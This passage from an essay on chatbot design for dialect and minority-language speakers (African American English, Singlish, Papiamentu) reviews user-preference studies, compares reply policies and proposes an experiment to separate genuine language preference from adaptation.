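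A preference for standard replies therefore doesn't show whether she wants to be understood in her own variety. In the studies by Finch and colleagues and in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, participants judged what a chatbot wrote or said but never wrote to it in dialect. Sandoval and colleagues' survey was also about what a model should produce. A company would be misusing the 70% figure if it cited it as a reason not to improve its chatbot's understanding of African American English.

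Speakers can want a tool to understand their dialect more than they want it to produce dialect. Blaschke and colleagues found that speakers of German dialects were more in favour of tools that accept dialect, such as voice assistants, than of tools that produce it, such as translation into dialect. African American users' frustration with voice technology also suggests that many people care about being understood, whatever they want to hear back.

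Some people want a reply in their own variety, but with less dialect than they use themselves. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared 100 pairs of replies per variety. Both replies in each pair were in dialect, but one followed the way users write and the other was meant to suit an assistant. The speakers strongly preferred the assistant's style and called the other too informal or colloquial. This doesn't mean that they wanted standard English, since neither reply was written in it.

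Some other speakers like chatbots that imitate them. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes an experiment in which speakers of Hindi and English preferred chatbots that mixed the two languages, especially ones that copied their own way of mixing. Mixing Hindi and English is ordinary between bilinguals, while African American English is closely tied to one community's history, so a chatbot that copies it can seem to be claiming an identity. The problem is smaller still for a separate language such as Papiamentu, because it is normal to answer a question in the language it was asked in.

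### What each design would cost

The simplest policy is to accept any variety and reply in standard English. For African American English, this suits the majority in the studies above and avoids caricature. It disadvantages the minority who want replies in dialect and anyone who has difficulty reading standard English. It also prevents the company from learning whether people would come to like replies in their own variety. The policy would be much worse for speakers of other languages, because a Papiamentu speaker with weak English might not understand the answer at all.

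Asking users once respects their choice, but a person may want dialect in a text message and standard English in an email. The question is also awkward, since the company must either ask everyone about every dialect or guess whom to ask, which could mean guessing their race. People may not give a stable answer either. In Oldenhof and colleagues' study of the Dutch street variety, 21 participants, about a quarter, answered inconsistently when asked twice whether they used it. Some may have thought at first that only people who used it could take part. A setting that people can easily change for each task would be safer than a single question at sign-up.

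To mirror a user, a model must judge which variety to use and how much of it. Kou and colleagues trained a small open model on preferences for dialect replies. Depending on the training run, the version with the most such training used between 1.07 and 9.47 times as much of the trained dialect in its replies to Singlish users as those users did in their own messages. It also began using dialect in replies to people who wrote standard English.

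A more careful method, which also penalised overdoing the dialect or using it uninvited, nearly eliminated the insertions for standard English users and reduced the Singlish figure to 0.79. But when users explicitly asked for standard English, the replies still contained 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, so the model did not fully follow their request. In the map game described earlier, participants did worse when the bot mixed Spanish and English randomly or ungrammatically, so clumsy mirroring can make a chatbot less useful as well as less pleasant.

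Opening in the local language would show people that the chatbot can use it, and might correct the belief that chatbots only work in English. But the chatbot would have to guess the language from something like location. A visitor to Curaçao might not speak Papiamentu, and a resident might be hoping to practise English. If the model handles Papiamentu badly, the greeting would also lead people to expect better Papiamentu than the model can produce. A short greeting in both English and the local language would avoid much of this, with the order varied so that English doesn't always come first.

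For languages, the best of these options seems to be greeting users in both languages, then replying in whichever one they write. For dialects, the evidence favours a chatbot that understands any dialect, replies in the standard by default and makes it easy to request other replies. Keeping this default wouldn't prove that people want standard replies, because many users never change a default.

### Telling a free choice from an adapted one

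In an experiment, researchers would first have to remove the ordinary reasons for using English. They could build one assistant in English and one in Papiamentu, and have bilingual judges confirm that their answers are equally good. Bilingual participants would start with an empty text box and a menu listing the two languages in random order. They would then choose an assistant for a first set of tasks, knowing that both work well.

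If most participants chose English at this point, unfamiliarity could still be the reason. The researchers would therefore have everyone use both assistants for a month each, with half starting in Papiamentu and half in English. After the second month, participants would choose again. The table shows three possible results, with invented figures for the share of people who choose English.

| Explanation | First choice | After Papiamentu, then English | After English, then Papiamentu |
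|---|---|---|---|
| English suits them better | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| They hadn't known what using Papiamentu would be like | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| They prefer whatever they used last | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The design is based on Elster's suggestion that a preference formed by learning should last when people return to their old circumstances, while one formed by habit should reverse. In the second row, people who have tried Papiamentu still want it after a month back in English. In the third, they prefer whichever language they have just been using, so neither their first choice nor their last shows much about what they want.

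For African American English, the hardest part would be making the dialect and standard English replies equally good. Speakers of the dialect should write or edit the replies, and the two versions should match in politeness and formality. Participants should also write their own messages, with some assigned to use dialect and others standard English. The researchers could then measure the value of being understood separately from the value of each kind of reply.

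Even a steady 70% for English would not rule out an adaptation that began in childhood, since two months can't undo years of schooling. Comparing the islands might help a little, because elementary schools teach in Papiamentu in Curaçao and in Dutch in Aruba. If students from Aruba were much more attached to English or Dutch with a chatbot than similar students from Curaçao, schooling might be one reason. But tourism also brings more English to Aruba, so the comparison could not settle the question alone.
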